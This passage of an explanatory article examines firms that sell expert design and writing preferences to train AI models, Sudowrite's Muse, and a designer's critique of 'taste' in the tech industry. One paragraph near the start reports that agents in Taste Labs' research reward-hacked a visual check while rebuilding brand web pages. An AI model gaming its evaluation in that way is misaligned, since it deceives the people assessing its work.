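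Catanzaro's announcement and Afonseca's interview contain no before-and-after results either. Afonseca says that designers immediately see how far behind the models are, which shows that the models have room to improve.

Catanzaro argues for expert data in general, based on conversations with teams at companies such as Runway, Figma, Character AI and Adobe. She reports that several teams added a lot of preference data from ordinary users and found that their models got better at satisfying those users' recorded preferences but worse on evaluations by experts. She gives no numbers and does not identify the teams, and her firm profits if laboratories believe her. Still, her account fits the split between expert and ordinary readers in the study of imitated authors. If she is right, crowd data can harm some products, but that would not show that Taste Labs's data is better.

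According to AI Engineer, the company also observed reward hacking in its own exploratory research, in which agents rebuild pages of a website to match a brand. The profile gives no rate and no example of what the agents did. The lesson it offers is that visual work is hard to evaluate when the agent also needs creative freedom. Loosening a strict check so that it doesn't reward copying gives the agent more ways to score well with a bad page.

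A laboratory could test the data by training two copies of a model, one on Taste Labs' comparisons and one on the same number from ordinary raters, then asking designers outside the network to compare the results without knowing which was which. Publishing the result would also show whether the experts' taste was shared beyond the people who nominated them. Outside researchers may be able to run a similar test. According to AI Engineer's speaker biography *Thais Castello Branco*, Taste Labs announced a research fellowship in August 2026 that offers computing power, custom data and a stipend for work on creativity and human preferences.

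### Sudowrite's Muse

Taste Labs has not yet extended its work to fiction, but Sudowrite, which makes software for novelists, already has a model built for prose, called Muse. AI Central's *Creativity Demands Specialization* reports that Sudowrite trained Muse on a curated collection of literary works used with consent. Writers can set a creativity dial from 1 to 11, and a style-matching system learns from samples of their work. AI Central is a newsletter that also promotes a rival fiction model, and it gives no sources for its account of Muse.

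As described, Muse gets its taste mainly from somebody's choice of books, whereas Taste Labs sells choices between outputs. The study of imitated authors showed that training on chosen books can work. But AI Central doesn't list the books, give the criteria for choosing them or describe any reward, so it is unclear whether Muse also had preference training. The creativity dial might only raise the temperature, which involves no judgement of which words are good. The style matching could involve training on a writer's samples or just inserting them into the prompt.

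AI Central says reviews consistently praise Muse for avoiding the habits of general-purpose models, and mentions its pacing, tension and subtext. It names no reviewer and cites no blind comparison. Muse is therefore an example of a different way to sell taste, but it isn't yet evidence that this approach works.

The rival project, from the publisher Castalia House, is more open about its selection. It plans to start with epic fantasy and a collection of about 100 canonical books. Whoever picks those books will influence the model's taste more than most raters do.

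### Nguyen's criticism

Nguyen's essay *Why We Like Things*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2026, is about the technology industry's enthusiasm for taste. It does not discuss Taste Labs. Drawing on her years as a designer at a start-up, Nguyen disputes the belief that taste is a private gift that some people have more of than others, and that it will keep those people valuable when machines can do everything else. She quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who calls taste "a new core skill", and objects that people who talk this way seldom explain what they mean.

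She also finds the belief inconsistent, because many of the same people expect AI to write novels and make films, which would seem to require taste. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that language models already contain judgements of taste, from the criticism they were trained on and from people's ratings of their answers. He attributes the claim that taste is the last ability unique to humans to industry leaders' anxiety about deskilling, since it is unclear what a person's job is if a model writes the code.

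Nguyen contrasts this with earlier attempts to teach taste. In the 1830s, British politicians worried that their factories made plenty of goods but the French made better-looking ones. A parliamentary committee's report led to public design schools. A century later, the artist Josef Albers, who had taught at the Bauhaus, had his American students criticise one another's work before he gave his own opinion. In both cases, taste was something people could learn, and Albers's students learned it partly by explaining what they saw.

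She notices how much her own education resembles the training of a model. As a teenager she looked at thousands of posters, magazines and websites and learned to recognise their styles, and later colleagues gave her feedback. She thinks people differ from models in what they select and why. For example, she ordered cardamom pastries because a girlfriend had grown up speaking Swedish at home, and she kept looking at 1990s Belgian fashion while working on software, though neither would look like useful training data for designing an app.

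She supports the point with an example from fiction. By her reading of a legal settlement, Anthropic's models have had access to at least 482,460 books. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 has not written a story that she enjoys more than those of Lydia Davis, who has almost certainly read fewer books. This is one reader's opinion, and it doesn't show that the selection of reading matters more than the reward, because a model with the right books and the wrong preference training might write just as badly.

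Nguyen's positive account comes from Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant. A person who calls something beautiful has to imagine how others would see it and try to persuade them, because no proof can force them to agree. On this account, a click on "A is better" records only the outcome of a discussion. If two designers argued about a page and one changed her mind, the dataset would keep only her final choice. Written reasons preserve more, but the designer writes them for a company's form rather than for someone who might reply.

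She also thinks good taste keeps changing, because people react against any preference that becomes dominant. The editor Gordon Lish cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length and helped make him famous as a minimalist. Lish also taught, and the critic Sven Birkerts complained that nearly all the writers he influenced produced the same slight, fragmentary fiction. Lish's strong taste had improved one writer's work and then made a group of writers alike, without any reward model.

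### What the builders can answer

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, told Fast Company Middle East that qualities people thought were uniquely human, such as creativity, keep turning out to be "patterns the models can learn". He expects models with taste very soon, though he sells the training. Like the other builders, he wasn't replying to Nguyen, and his prediction doesn't address her point that people take part in changing what good taste is.

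Ben Huffman, whose company Contra also sells creative professionals' judgements, doesn't believe a model can have taste, but he thinks it can produce better work after learning from people who do. Catanzaro similarly says Taste Labs aims to avoid crude and incoherent work before trying for anything exceptional. A model that stops producing clashing colours or empty metaphors is useful whether or not it takes part in a culture. The blind rankings of edited paragraphs give some evidence that learning from people with taste can improve a model's prose.

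Castello Branco can also accept much of Nguyen's description. She says that taste depends on context and changes with time, that people can disagree without either being wrong, and that the average of two tastes may please nobody. Newmoney reports that the company's management wants tools that respond to the variety of taste and does not aim to replace human intention. This position is the best reply to the charge that the industry treats taste as a single ranking, but it is weakened by the company's recruitment, which still depends on deciding who has exceptional taste.

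The builders have a weaker answer to the problem of fashion. Nick Heiner of Surge expects to need people indefinitely, because somebody has to keep telling the models what good work looks like. That would keep the data current, but it could also speed up the cycle that Nguyen describes. Fast Company Middle East reports that the look of Claude Design, a tool Anthropic launched in April 2026, is already spreading across the internet. Ben Blumenrose, an investor and designer, says he can recognise machine-made sites by their gradients and floating dashboards. He expects human designers to respond with stranger, more personal websites. If they do, models trained on what experts liked this year will learn a style that those experts may soon tire of.
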